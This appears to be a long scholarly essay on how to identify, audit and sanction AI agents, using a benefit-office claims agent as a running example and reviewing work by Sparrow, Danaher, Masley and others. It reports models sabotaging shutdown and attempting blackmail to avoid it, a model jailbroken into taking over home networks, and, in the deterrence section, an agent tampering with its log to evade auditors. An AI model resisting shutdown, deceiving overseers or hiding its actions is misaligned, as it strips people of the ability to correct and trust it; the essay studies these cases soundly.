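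Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts even this long. A model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word), and Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on stored internal results from every earlier token. Llama 3 70B is at least 20 times smaller than the leading models, but its prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 connections to these stored results (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions), and each connection carries 128 numbers. This is good evidence of continuity within a conversation. Most complaints arrive after the conversation has ended, but anyone who kept the weights and the text could recompute the stored results months later, because the results depend only on those two things.

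A persona is the character that a model presents, such as a patient and helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin consider two persona-based views serious rivals to the virtual instance. The persona is close to what people blame in one another, since it consists of lasting dispositions. But one persona can appear in a million conversations that have no contact with each other, and it can change by accident. In experiments on "emergent misalignment", models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated contexts.

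An agent with memory keeps notes, commitments and unfinished work from one task to the next. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the model as a resource that such an agent uses for a time, so the agent can continue after the model is replaced. Finally, the deployed service is the product or office function, such as "the claims service", whichever model runs it.

The table shows what happens to each candidate when people copy, merge, update or retire the technology behind it.

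| Candidate | Copying | Merging | Updating the model | Retiring the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy is the same set of numbers | Engineers can average two related sets into a third | Retraining produces a different set | The file survives if someone keeps it |
| Running copy | A second, separate copy starts | Copies can pool results but remain separate | It ends when the operator loads new weights | It ends |
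| Conversation | It splits into branches with a shared past | One conversation can take in another's text | It continues as a thread but not as a virtual instance | Only the transcript remains |
| Persona | It appears in every copy | The result is hard to predict | It may survive or shift | It may reappear in a successor |
| Agent with memory | Two agents have one past | One agent has two pasts | It continues if its memory and authority carry over | It can move to another model |
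| Deployed service | All the copies act for the one service | Two services can combine, as two offices can | It continues | It continues on another model or closes |

The best way to decide what counts as the same AI system depends on the purpose. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which is about protecting systems that might be conscious, treats each running instance as a separate subject and a major update as possibly a new one. That is cautious if deleting a copy might harm someone. It would be a poor rule for a regulator, because a company could clear its system's record by releasing a major update.

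Asking the model what it is doesn't settle the matter either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training with five self-conceptions, in which a model's "I" refers to its weights, the current instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each has its own criteria for what the model would count as surviving. If a developer can choose a model's answer by training it, the answer is weak evidence of what the model is.

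### Seventeen copies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib open *How to Count AIs* with an invented story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that connectivity can improve by 60 per cent.

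Three months afterwards, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because one or more of the AIs entered default passwords. The FBI agents say this is a felony. The householder asks Claude to investigate, and learns that the Qwen agents, which no longer exist, consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost. An agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, and nobody claims that agent. The original Claude and its copies could count as one Claude or as eighteen, even leaving aside the other firms' systems.

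Most of this is already possible. Kimi K2.5 is available today, and its developer says the model can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents.

An investigator first needs thin identity, which links each action to a responsible human or firm. In one version of the story, the culprit is a stranger who tricked a GPT-7 instance into ignoring its safety restrictions and told it to take over home networks. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and these set a trap for an innocent Claude. An investigator reading the log would suspect Claude and the householder, though neither is to blame. Tracing also takes more than good records, because some people don't want to be found. Even careful users may prefer their agents to be hard to trace, since they might be liable for what their agents do.

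Sometimes an AI agent has no living owner to trace, even when the record of ownership is perfect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death.

Now suppose that no human was malicious or careless, and that a sub-agent wrongly concluded that the contractor's router was open to the public. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law should then be able to act on the agent itself, and compares the case to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, it could not act on the employee, who could most easily have prevented the deaths. Acting on an agent requires thick identity, a way to identify which entities share a set of goals, so that consequences fall where they will affect behaviour. The test is functional, since the entities only have to act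 as though they were pursuing those goals.

The article explains the test with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. A court that wanted to deter the twins would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, even though they have two bodies in both cases.

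By this test, seventeen copies would be one agent if they all cared about the householder's connection, and seventeen agents if each cared only about finishing its own subtask. Nobody can reliably tell which case applies, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one, and researchers can't yet read goals from the weights.

*How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research that give a hint of how models regard their copies. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. The article infers that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the added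 line also sounds like science fiction, and the models may have been continuing a familiar plot. A better test would give a model a real choice between its own task and a copy's.

### Shedding an identity by copying

A person who changes her name leaves her qualifications and credit history behind, but an agent can copy its skills, plans and useful memories to a new identity and leave only its record. *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent built for open networks, argues that reputation can't build up without a persistent identity, because every interaction starts from zero. But an agent with a bad reputation would benefit from starting again.

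Copying also makes impersonation easy. Two copies of an agent can hold the same memories and give the same answers about who they are. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* deals with this by separating memory from authority. When an agent moves to a new server, its authority passes to the new copy in a single step, and from then on only that copy may act as the agent's continuation. Any other copy is a replica or a descendant.

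The rule in effect answers Parfit's division case by designating one copy as the original's successor. This works well for contracts, where a customer needs to know which copy will fulfill the contract. It works less well for wrongdoing, because every copy inherits whatever led the original to misbehave. A forum that wants to prevent a repetition has to deal with all the copies, including those the rule doesn't recognize as the successor.

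### Identifiers for agents

Much of the work on identifying agents starts from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). *IDs for AI Systems* compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up the history of a particular plane. The ID has a unique identifier, with one part for the system and another for the instance, and it carries or links to information such as safety documents and past incidents. An "instance" is roughly one chat session, so it is closer to a conversation than to a running copy of the system.

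The proposal includes tentative rules for difficult cases. A saved session keeps its ID when a user reloads it. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A system assembled from several instances gets a new ID that links to its parts, and a retrained model gets a new system identifier that links to the old one. The rules record lineage, which is usually all an investigator needs, without settling which branch is the "real" continuation.

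Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam calls. The agent starts sub-agents, possibly with several companies, and the phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. The police can then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and the user. Current tokens don't allow this. The token in the PocketOS case could not show whether a person or an agent had sent the request. In the OpenClaw case, nobody could find out for a week who was running the agent, and an ID linked to the user's account might have shortened that time.

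A determined user can avoid the links by pasting the text of an old session into a new one, or by running an open model at home. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that thieves could steal IDs, so a service that receives an ID must check that it is unaltered, that it came from its supposed issuer, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Chan and colleagues advise against using IDs as the only evidence in an investigation, because a stolen one could incriminate an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge it.

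IDs could also give an agent more to lose by dropping its identity. Chan and colleagues suggest that services that handle financial transactions could limit how often systems without IDs may use them. A service could go further and limit all newcomers until they had built up a good record, so that an agent that dropped its old name would lose the access that went with it. Honest newcomers would also be delayed, though, and an agent that needed only one large transaction might be able to borrow an established ID.

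In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. Designers have since produced more of them. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes separate projects for proving an agent's identity, recording whose authority it acts under, helping other agents find it and logging chains of requests. SoulAuth itself can record that events before and after a move to new software belong to the same actor, but it explicitly does not decide whether the result is "the same mind".

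Thick identity depends on the answer to that further question, and finding it requires tests of behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes one for agents in use. The test starts with a written record of what should stay constant in an agent, including its commitments, values and rules for authorising changes, and checks whether the agent still behaves accordingly when a different model runs it. Each model starts fresh, and the test doesn't follow one agent through a real move from one model to another, so it can't show how an agent changes as its memories accumulate.

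### A refusal in March, a complaint in October

Suppose the benefit office uses an agent with memory to decide claims. On 12 March the agent refuses the woman's disability claim because it finds no medical form. In September the developer retires the model, and the office moves the agent's memory and instructions to a newer one. The woman has been in hospital, and her complaint arrives in October.

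By then the running copy is long gone, and the conversation survives only if the office kept the log. The developer may or may not still have the weights. The agent continues under its old identifier, perhaps with much the same persona, and the claims service is still open. If the woman asks why she got nothing, the new model can read the log and answer, "I refused your claim because I found no form." But it is like an official who has taken over a colleague's cases, and its "I" would mislead her if she took the answer as first-hand testimony.

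The auditor needs the records as they stood on 12 March: the documents on file, the agent's instructions, the model version and the contents of the agent's memory. The agent has been revising its memory for seven months, so the October version may contain notes that didn't exist when it refused the claim, and may lack others that influenced the decision. To rerun the decision, the auditor also needs the old weights. Giving the same file to the new model would only show whether the office would make the same mistake today.

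Recourse doesn't depend on the old model at all, because the office can still reverse the refusal and pay the arrears.

A regulator can fine the office, which is still the same body it was in March. Sanctioning the AI is harder. The model's retirement in September was not a sanction, because no forum had judged anything and the developer had its own reasons. Restricting the agent in October would sanction a system with the same goals only if those goals had carried over to the new model. If the agent refused the claim because a note in its memory said to treat unmatched forms as missing, the tendency probably carried over with the note. If the tendency came from the old model's weights, the regulator would be restricting a system that might never have refused the claim.

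An apology usually includes a promise not to do it again. A retired model can't act on that promise because it will decide no more claims, but the office can, and perhaps the agent that now does the work can too.

| Mechanism | What must persist | Position in October | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Records of the decision, and the weights for a rerun | Available if the office and the developer kept them | The office deletes its logs or overwrites the agent's memory |
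| Recourse | An office able to reverse the decision | Available | The office closes and no successor takes over its duties |
| Sanction | A bearer of the same goals | The office is available; the agent is only if its goals moved with it | The goals were in the retired weights, or a copy carries on under another name |
| Apology | A party able to keep a promise about future conduct | The office, and perhaps the current agent | Whoever makes the promise has no say over later decisions |

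In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models after they are retired. According to *How to Count AIs*, it did so partly because models sometimes act to avoid being shut down. A model might accept retirement more readily if it expected to survive. The article points out that this works only if what is preserved shares the goals of the system facing shutdown. If those goals belong to a single conversation, or to an agent with its own memory, preserving the weights alone won't preserve them.

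Preserved weights are useful to the auditor whichever view is right, because they make a rerun possible. But storing a model doesn't commit a developer to running it for an outsider, and the weights don't contain the benefit office's instructions, the agent's memory or the woman's file. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay accessible after an instance ends, and note that financial institutions already have to keep records for set periods. A benefit office would need to save a copy of the agent's memory and instructions with each refusal, and keep it for at least as long as the claimant has the right to complain.

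## Stakes and sanctions

If the records survive and a regulator knows by October which agent refused the disability claim, which office used the agent, and which developer built it, the regulator still has to choose a sanction. The right sanction depends on its purpose, and each purpose requires something different of the party sanctioned.

| Purpose | How the sanction works | What the sanctioned party must be like |
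|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The prospect of a loss changes conduct beforehand | It has goals, foresees the loss and has enough to lose |
| Incapacitation | It removes the power to do the same harm again | It depends on something the forum can withhold |
| Correction | It changes whatever tendency led to the harm | It can change, and the change lasts |
| Compensation | It moves money or other resources to the victim | It has assets |
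| Retribution | It gives the wrongdoer what it deserves | It is culpable and, on many accounts, able to suffer |
| Public condemnation | It declares openly that the conduct was wrong | People see it as the author of the act; some would add that it must understand the message |

Neither compensation nor incapacitation requires a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes how a court can arrest a ship and sell it, or its cargo, to pay a judgment when the owner stays away. An AI agent could similarly pay damages if it held assets or insurance. The office can incapacitate the agent by canceling its access to the case files, which stops it from refusing more claims, provided that the office finds every copy of the agent.

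Public condemnation is partly addressed to people other than the wrongdoer. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public wish to punish AI, summarises the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, who accept that punishing an AI system could express condemnation and discourage other people from developing similar products. Neither effect depends on the system noticing anything. Abbott and Sarch still think the drawbacks of punishing AI would be too great, and would prefer to designate a "responsible person" who is liable for the system's crimes.

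One measure can serve some of these purposes and work against others. Withdrawing the agent prevents further wrongful refusals but doesn't pay the woman her arrears. A fine big enough to close the office would deter other offices but might leave nobody to pay her.

### The deterrence calculation

Stakes matter most for deterrence, and simple arithmetic shows how much an actor needs to have at stake. Suppose the benefit office scores its agent on the number of claims it closes, and the agent can gain 100 points by refusing claims without searching for misfiled forms. An auditor catches this one time in five. A penalty of F points then lowers the agent's score by F/5 on average, so the penalty must exceed 500 points to outweigh the gain.

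Now suppose the agent has only 50 points to lose. However large the official penalty, its expected loss is a fifth of 50, or 10, so it still gains 90 points on average. Better auditing alone wouldn't help, because even an agent certain of getting caught would give up 50 points to gain 100. If the auditor could also cancel the 100 points, the agent would have 150 to lose, and misconduct would lose it points on average once the auditor caught more than two cases in three.

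Penalizing the wrong target also weakens deterrence. If half the penalties fall on the wrong copy, the copy that misbehaved has a one-in-ten chance of being penalized, and the penalty needed to deter it doubles to 1,000. Copies that share a goal are an exception, as with the twins Anna and Betty.

The agent may also be able to hide what it did. Suppose it can cut the chance of detection from one in five to one in twenty by tampering with its log. A penalty of 600 points would have deterred it when its expected loss was 120 points, but tampering reduces that loss to 30. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the penalty above 2,000. Higher penalties also make tampering more attractive, because it reduces the agent's expected loss by 90 points when the penalty is 600 and by 300 points when it is 2,000.

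The calculation makes several assumptions about the agent, none of them about feelings. The agent's goals must be stable enough for it to weigh a later loss against an earlier gain, and the loss must affect those goals. A fine won't deter an agent whose goal is to close claims unless money helps it close them. The agent must know about the penalty before it acts, believe that the penalty will follow, and estimate the odds roughly correctly. It must also judge risks by their average outcome, since a very cautious agent would need a smaller threat and a reckless one a larger threat. An agent that will shut down on Friday has no reason to consider a hearing in October unless its goals extend beyond Friday.

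The office meets the assumptions much more easily than its agent does. It has a budget, it will probably exist next year, and its managers can read the regulations. If every 100 dollars it saves by careless refusals brings a one-in-five chance of a fine above 500 dollars, it has a reason to make the agent search properly. *How to Count AIs* argues that such fines won't always be enough, because the people behind an agent may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Checking every decision would cost even careful owners more than the agent saves them.

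### Do current models respond to penalties?

Training is clear evidence that penalties can change what a model does. Developers give a model a negative reward when it produces undesirable output, such as an offensive message, and the model generalises from many such cases to a set of values. This counts against the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that AI systems cannot learn from sanctions, at least if a negative reward is enough like a sanction.

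An AI system may learn a narrower lesson from retraining than its developer intended. *How to Count AIs* compares retraining to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may stop urinating in the living room but continue in the bedroom. Similarly, a claims agent retrained on misfiled medical forms might continue to ignore misfiled bank statements.

Training differs from deterrence because a negative reward changes a model's weights whether or not the model predicted it. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so a fine imposed after deployment doesn't change the agent unless a developer retrains the model or someone adds information about the fine to the agent's memory or instructions.

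To be deterred, a model has to act differently because of a loss it expects. Experiments on shutdown come closer to showing this. *How to Count AIs* cites work by Lynch and colleagues in which models, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These models behaved as if shutdown were worth preventing, which is part of what deterrence requires. But the threat produced misconduct, as one would expect given the incentive to hide, and, as in the o3 experiment, the models may have been acting out a familiar story.

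A more direct test would offer a model a profitable shortcut that breaks a rule, and vary both the penalty and the chance of detection. If the model weighs expected losses, a penalty of 600 with a 20% chance of detection should deter it about as well as a penalty of 1,200 with a 10% chance. Neither should deter it much if the prompt makes clear that the penalty will fall on an unrelated system. If the model behaved equally well in every condition, including one with a trivial penalty, it would most likely be following the rule because the prompt mentioned it. That would be welcome, but it would not be an effect of the penalty.

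### Sanction or repair

Retraining or restricting the model, like its retirement in September, is a sanction only if it follows from a forum's judgement. A developer that notices its model ignores misfiled forms and retrains it is making a repair, but if a tribunal hears the case and orders the same retraining, the order is a sanction on whoever must pay for the work and admit the fault. It is a sanction on the model as well only if it takes away something the model acts to keep.

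Retraining is an unusual penalty because it can change the goals that would make it a loss. A retrained model may no longer tend to pursue what it lost, whereas a released prisoner usually still wants much of what prison kept from him. The prospect of retraining could still deter a model, even if the retrained model wouldn't object to the change. For example, a model that aims to close claims quickly has a reason to avoid losing that aim.

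Restriction is closer to an ordinary penalty. The office might let the agent recommend refusals but no longer issue them. The agent would then keep its goals but have less power to achieve them. Withdrawal incapacitates the agent completely, but deters it only if its goals extend beyond its current task.

Some legal writers have tried to find direct equivalents of human punishments for AI systems. According to Ungless and colleagues, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy treats deletion as a form of capital punishment and proposes putting an AI system to work for the community in place of community service or a fine. Critics have called these proposals poorly thought out. The public might not accept them either, since research has found that people don't see switching off a machine as inherently harmful to it.

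### Whether punishment has to hurt

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives a well-known argument that nobody could punish a machine of any foreseeable kind. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it made no targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

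Sparrow asks who should answer for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict or control the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but the orders did not determine what it did. The remaining candidate is the machine. Holding it morally responsible means saying that it deserves praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment, so it must be possible, at least in principle, to punish it. Sparrow assumes that, on the most plausible theories, punishment must make its target suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering.

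Sparrow concedes that an intelligent machine would probably have internal states that function like desires, and that people could frustrate these by docking its wages, confining it through its programming, damaging it or destroying it. He thinks this might satisfy a need for revenge without being punishment. In his view, it would be no use telling a victim's grieving relative that the machine is "suffering" because its gears need oil or because it can't go online to play chess.

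He adds the test that if the machine turned out to be innocent, perhaps because another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Retraining seems to fail this test. If the benefit office retrained its agent and then discovered that a scanner had lost the woman's form, it might restore the old version, but few people would think the office owed the agent anything. Most people evidently regard retraining as repair, though they could be mistaken about the agent.

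A machine that passed the test would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's death. But armies want such machines partly to avoid soldiers' deaths. Sparrow compares the weapons he expects in the foreseeable future to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be responsible for those choices. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be able to bear responsibility for deaths in war.

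Sparrow's assumption about suffering is plausible for retribution, but sanctions can serve their other purposes without it. Grounding the aircraft would incapacitate it whatever it felt. Docking its wages could deter it if it foresaw the loss and needed the money. So the argument shows at most that a forum couldn't give such a machine what it deserved. Sparrow would reply that a charge of war crimes is about desert.

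*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) answers him more directly. It argues that engineers will someday be able to build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to human criticism and blame, and that they should aim to do so. Such robots would be blameworthy, and the good effects of punishing them would be one reason to punish them. But a robot that changes its behavior after a rebuke may be treating the rebuke as another instruction, so its designers would have to show that it was responding to the moral reason for the rebuke.

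### Danaher's retribution gap

Danaher has a different concern, which is what happens to the human wish to punish when nobody deserves punishment. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. Robots will cause more and more such harms.
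3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people responsible for them.
4. But often neither the robots nor those people will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people pay to punish those who break group norms. He also relies on studies by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people match punishment to blameworthiness even when they claim to favour deterrence. For the fourth step, he argues that robots may have no real beliefs or intentions, or no sensitivity to moral reasons. He adds that their makers often neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it, and where a large team built the robot, each member's share of the blame may be tiny.

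Danaher distinguishes this gap from a gap in compensation, which the law can fill fairly easily by making a manufacturer pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. Desert can't be transferred from one person to another in this way.

Danaher's definition of retribution also allows a less demanding view than Sparrow's. He writes that wrongdoers should "suffer some harm or setback to interests". A rich man who never notices that he has paid a fine suffers a setback to his interests but feels no pain. If a setback is enough, an agent with goals might be a candidate for retribution, though Danaher would still ask whether it was culpable. Whether moral agency requires a capacity for pain is a separate question.

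A strict retributivist might object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the frustrated wish to punish is dangerous anyway. People may find scapegoats, or lose trust in the law and turn to vigilantism. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to depend less on retribution.

Another objection is that people could punish the robot and feel better. Danaher recalls a scene in the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. But he thinks that people who got satisfaction this way would be deceiving themselves, and that companies could exploit them. Studies have found that people blame a robot less when it explains what it is doing or when it looks less human. A manufacturer that wanted its robots to take the blame would therefore have a reason to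 make them look human and to keep them from explaining what they are doing.

The law could instead hold company managers responsible for their robots, as it holds commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher cites the case of the Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The Allies executed Yamashita for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A rule that strict could punish managers who don't deserve it and discourage useful products such as safer cars.

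How often the gap arises depends on how often no human was culpable. Danaher counts only intention, recklessness and gross negligence as culpable, not ordinary carelessness. By that standard, many accidents that don't involve robots already leave a gap. A family whose house burns down because an electrician made an honest mistake may receive money and see nobody punished. Robots would make such cases more common, but courts have long dealt with them.

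*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the wish for retribution itself. It classes retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning roughly that they concern what is right regardless of the consequences, and offers a debunking argument that gives people reason to distrust such intuitions. If the argument works, the retribution gap loses much of its moral importance, though the danger of scapegoating would remain as long as people still had these intuitions.

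### Do people want AI systems punished?

Danaher's first and third steps are partly empirical, and *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) tests them. Lima, Cha and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human acting either under supervision or with complete autonomy.

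Participants rated how much punishment the agent deserved on a four-point scale. The mean was 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for AI programs and robots, so people wanted to punish the machines, but much less than they wanted to punish humans. Those who read about an AI program or robot also answered questions on a five-point scale with zero in the middle. On average, they doubted that punishing it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), but thought it could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting it have assets (−0.96) or physical independence (−0.55), although it would be hard to fine or imprison it without them.

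Participants who expected punishment to deter (correlation .34) or to achieve retribution (.28) were somewhat keener to punish the machines, while those with more faith in reform were no keener (−.02). This counts against the idea that participants wanted the machines corrected and called it punishment. A replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 people supported the main findings. Still, the participants were judging invented cases with no consequences for themselves, and they did so before most people had used a capable chatbot.

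People sometimes punish machines even at a loss to themselves. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that Ungless and colleagues describe, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Such experiments are difficult to design because somebody has to decide what the machine loses. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) studied how people punish selfish decisions made after advice from a human or an AI system. Participants could spend their own money to punish the decision-maker but not the adviser. The paper calls costly punishment of an AI adviser "not trivial" to implement, since earlier research found that people's treatment of machines varies with how experimenters set up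 the machines' payoffs. Participants might well fine a machine differently if its owner paid the fine than if the fine were only a number on a screen.

Punishing a machine also seems to satisfy people less than punishing a human. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly, but had a weaker sense that justice had been done than when they punished humans. Two follow-up studies replicated only some of the findings, and Eng and Yam conclude only that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice".

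This matters if one purpose of punishment is to satisfy the victim, as Mulligan argues in *Revenge Against Robots*. Mulligan doubts that punishing the developer instead would work, because victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues call the possible shortfall a "satisfaction gap" and want researchers to find out how large it is. If Eng and Yam are also right, the victim of an AI system may be dissatisfied whichever party the court punishes.

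### Masley's reply

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a response to the slide attributed to IBM, the blogger Andy Masley says he thinks that worrying about how to punish computers misses the point. He agrees that nobody can socially punish a computer for a bad decision, but he sees social punishment as "just a means to a goal" of better behaviour or less harm. He adds that it often works poorly, since many people go on behaving terribly afterwards.

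Masley argues that companies have far more power to correct software than to correct human workers. He imagines an employer who performs brain surgery on an employee because she keeps giving wrong answers, and a company that kills and replaces 20 million representatives because a few of them gave dangerous advice. Doing this to people would be an atrocity, but companies routinely do the equivalent to software. Software is also easier to watch. When a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a cat in San Francisco, the company's name was on the side of the car, whereas human drivers who hit animals often speed away before anyone can read the number plate.

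If the purpose is incapacitation or correction, Masley has a good case. One update can stop every copy of the claims agent from ignoring misfiled forms, while disciplining one official does little to change the habits of the others. But his comparison with surgery makes correction sound more precise than it is. A reader commenting on the essay points out that if engineers had written the system line by line, they could find the faulty line and be confident in the repair, but they can't do this when the system learned its behaviour.

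A more serious problem is that the essay treats control by an owner as accountability. Masley's examples depend on companies that have something to lose. He expects Waymo to improve its cars because even minor bad publicity could cost it a lot of money, and he thinks OpenAI is easier to pressure than a crowd of anonymous people online. In both cases the public calls a company to account, and the company then changes its software. These examples support holding companies accountable for their computers, but they give little evidence about whether the computers themselves are accountable.

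Masley writes that computers live in a "totalitarian surveillance state", and recommends keeping them there. But watching a state's citizens closely doesn't make its rulers answer to anyone. Suppose the benefit office monitors every decision its agent makes, and retrains it whenever it approves too many claims. The agent would be easy to watch and correct, but each correction would make it more likely to refuse people like the woman with the missing form. She had no say in what counted as an error, and the office never had to explain its standard to her or to a tribunal. A forum that wanted to change the standard would have to question the office.

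## Care for those affected

An official might search for a missing medical form because he fears a fine, or because the woman who sent it can't pay her rent without the benefit. The fine gives him a stake, since he could lose something himself, while care is concern for what other people could lose. On his last day before retirement, when no auditor is due, he no longer has a penalty to fear, but if he cares about the claimants, he still has the same reason to search.

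Care can be weak, steady or felt. An actor has weak care if expecting worse harm to others would make it more likely to act differently. It has steady care if this holds across situations, whether or not anyone is watching, and if it will give up other goals to prevent the harm. Felt care adds an experience, such as distress at the woman's situation. Weak and steady care are functional, and a test of behaviour could find them in a machine, whereas felt care is phenomenal. Feeling doesn't guarantee steadiness, since an official can feel sorry for the woman and still go home early instead of helping her.

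### Vallor and Vierkant on vulnerability

Writers on AI often discuss a "responsibility gap", in which no party meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm. The idea comes from a 2004 paper by Matthias. Like Sparrow, he argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so blaming its maker or operator would be unfair, and that the machine can't bear blame either. On this view, the gap exists because people lack knowledge and control.

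Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, disagree with this diagnosis. They argue that people often lack knowledge and control too, and that we are still justified in holding one another responsible because doing so makes people more responsible over time. This works because people are vulnerable to one another. AI systems are not vulnerable in this way, and the people who build and run them usually aren't either.

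Vallor and Vierkant cite psychological research on hidden influences to support the claim about knowledge and control. In one study, glimpses of a national flag led participants to vote for parties closer to the political center. They admit that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. Their own example of a clinician who misses a diagnosis is more persuasive. She can't say why she missed it, even in hindsight, yet both she and the patient know that she must answer for it.

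But the clinician does have some knowledge and control. She knew she was diagnosing a patient, and she could have asked a colleague. Someone who runs an automated system may not know that a particular decision was made. The research could also support the opposite conclusion, that people are less responsible than we suppose, and some philosophers do draw it. So Vallor and Vierkant show that knowledge and control don't separate people cleanly from machines, but a large difference in degree could still matter.

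Their forward-looking justification comes from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer. On this view, being responsible is a skill that needs constant practice, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait. For example, a patient's sense of betrayal may lead the clinician to check more of her guesses with colleagues.

But people also blame those whom blame can't improve. In a review of David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) mentions the anger people feel towards the dead. Talbert raises the example against Shoemaker, but it also poses a difficulty for Vallor and Vierkant. They could reply that blaming the dead teaches the living. But then the target of blame doesn't have to learn anything, and blaming a machine might teach people too.

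Vallor and Vierkant introduce vulnerability through what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. They hold that the victim's indignation and the wrongdoer's shame motivate change. Their notion of vulnerability combines stakes with care. The clinician's stakes are her reputation, income and professional standing, but the patient's pain can also move her directly.

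Vallor and Vierkant discuss Gogoshin, who denies that a responsible agent needs emotions. She argues that a machine qualifies if it can reliably behave according to moral norms, and that engineers have plausible ways to bring this about. Vallor and Vierkant answer that people hold one another responsible in order to develop moral agents, not just to produce good behaviour. They write that a machine's good conduct derives entirely from the moral understanding of the people who design, use and regulate it. They add that nobody would call an asteroid responsible because engineers could steer it away from Earth.

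The asteroid is a poor comparison for a system that can read a complaint and change its next decision in response. Vallor and Vierkant also allow that something other than emotion might supply the motivation. Even then, they argue, people would lose something if they could no longer address one another as vulnerable equals, because trust, solidarity and self-understanding depend on doing so. That may well be true, but the claim is about what human relationships need, and a tribunal could review a refusal without that kind of address.

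The claim that machines are invulnerable is made with little argument. Vallor and Vierkant write that it "goes without saying" that non-sentient artefacts can't take part in a mutual recognition of vulnerability. That follows if vulnerability has to be felt. But if being vulnerable means that a person's suffering or anger can change what a system does, we would need experiments to find out whether machines are vulnerable.

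Vallor and Vierkant argue much more fully that those affected by an AI system can't reach the people behind it. Suppose a patient uploads her lab results to an automated system, and its wrong diagnosis leaves her permanently disabled. The only medical professional involved works on a team with engineers and data scientists, and checks samples of the system's output. Nobody on the team has met the patient, and it isn't clear that any of them owes her an answer. Vallor and Vierkant then imagine a medic who invented, built and deployed the system alone. He may be just as unable to explain the error, but nobody would doubt that he has to answer for it.

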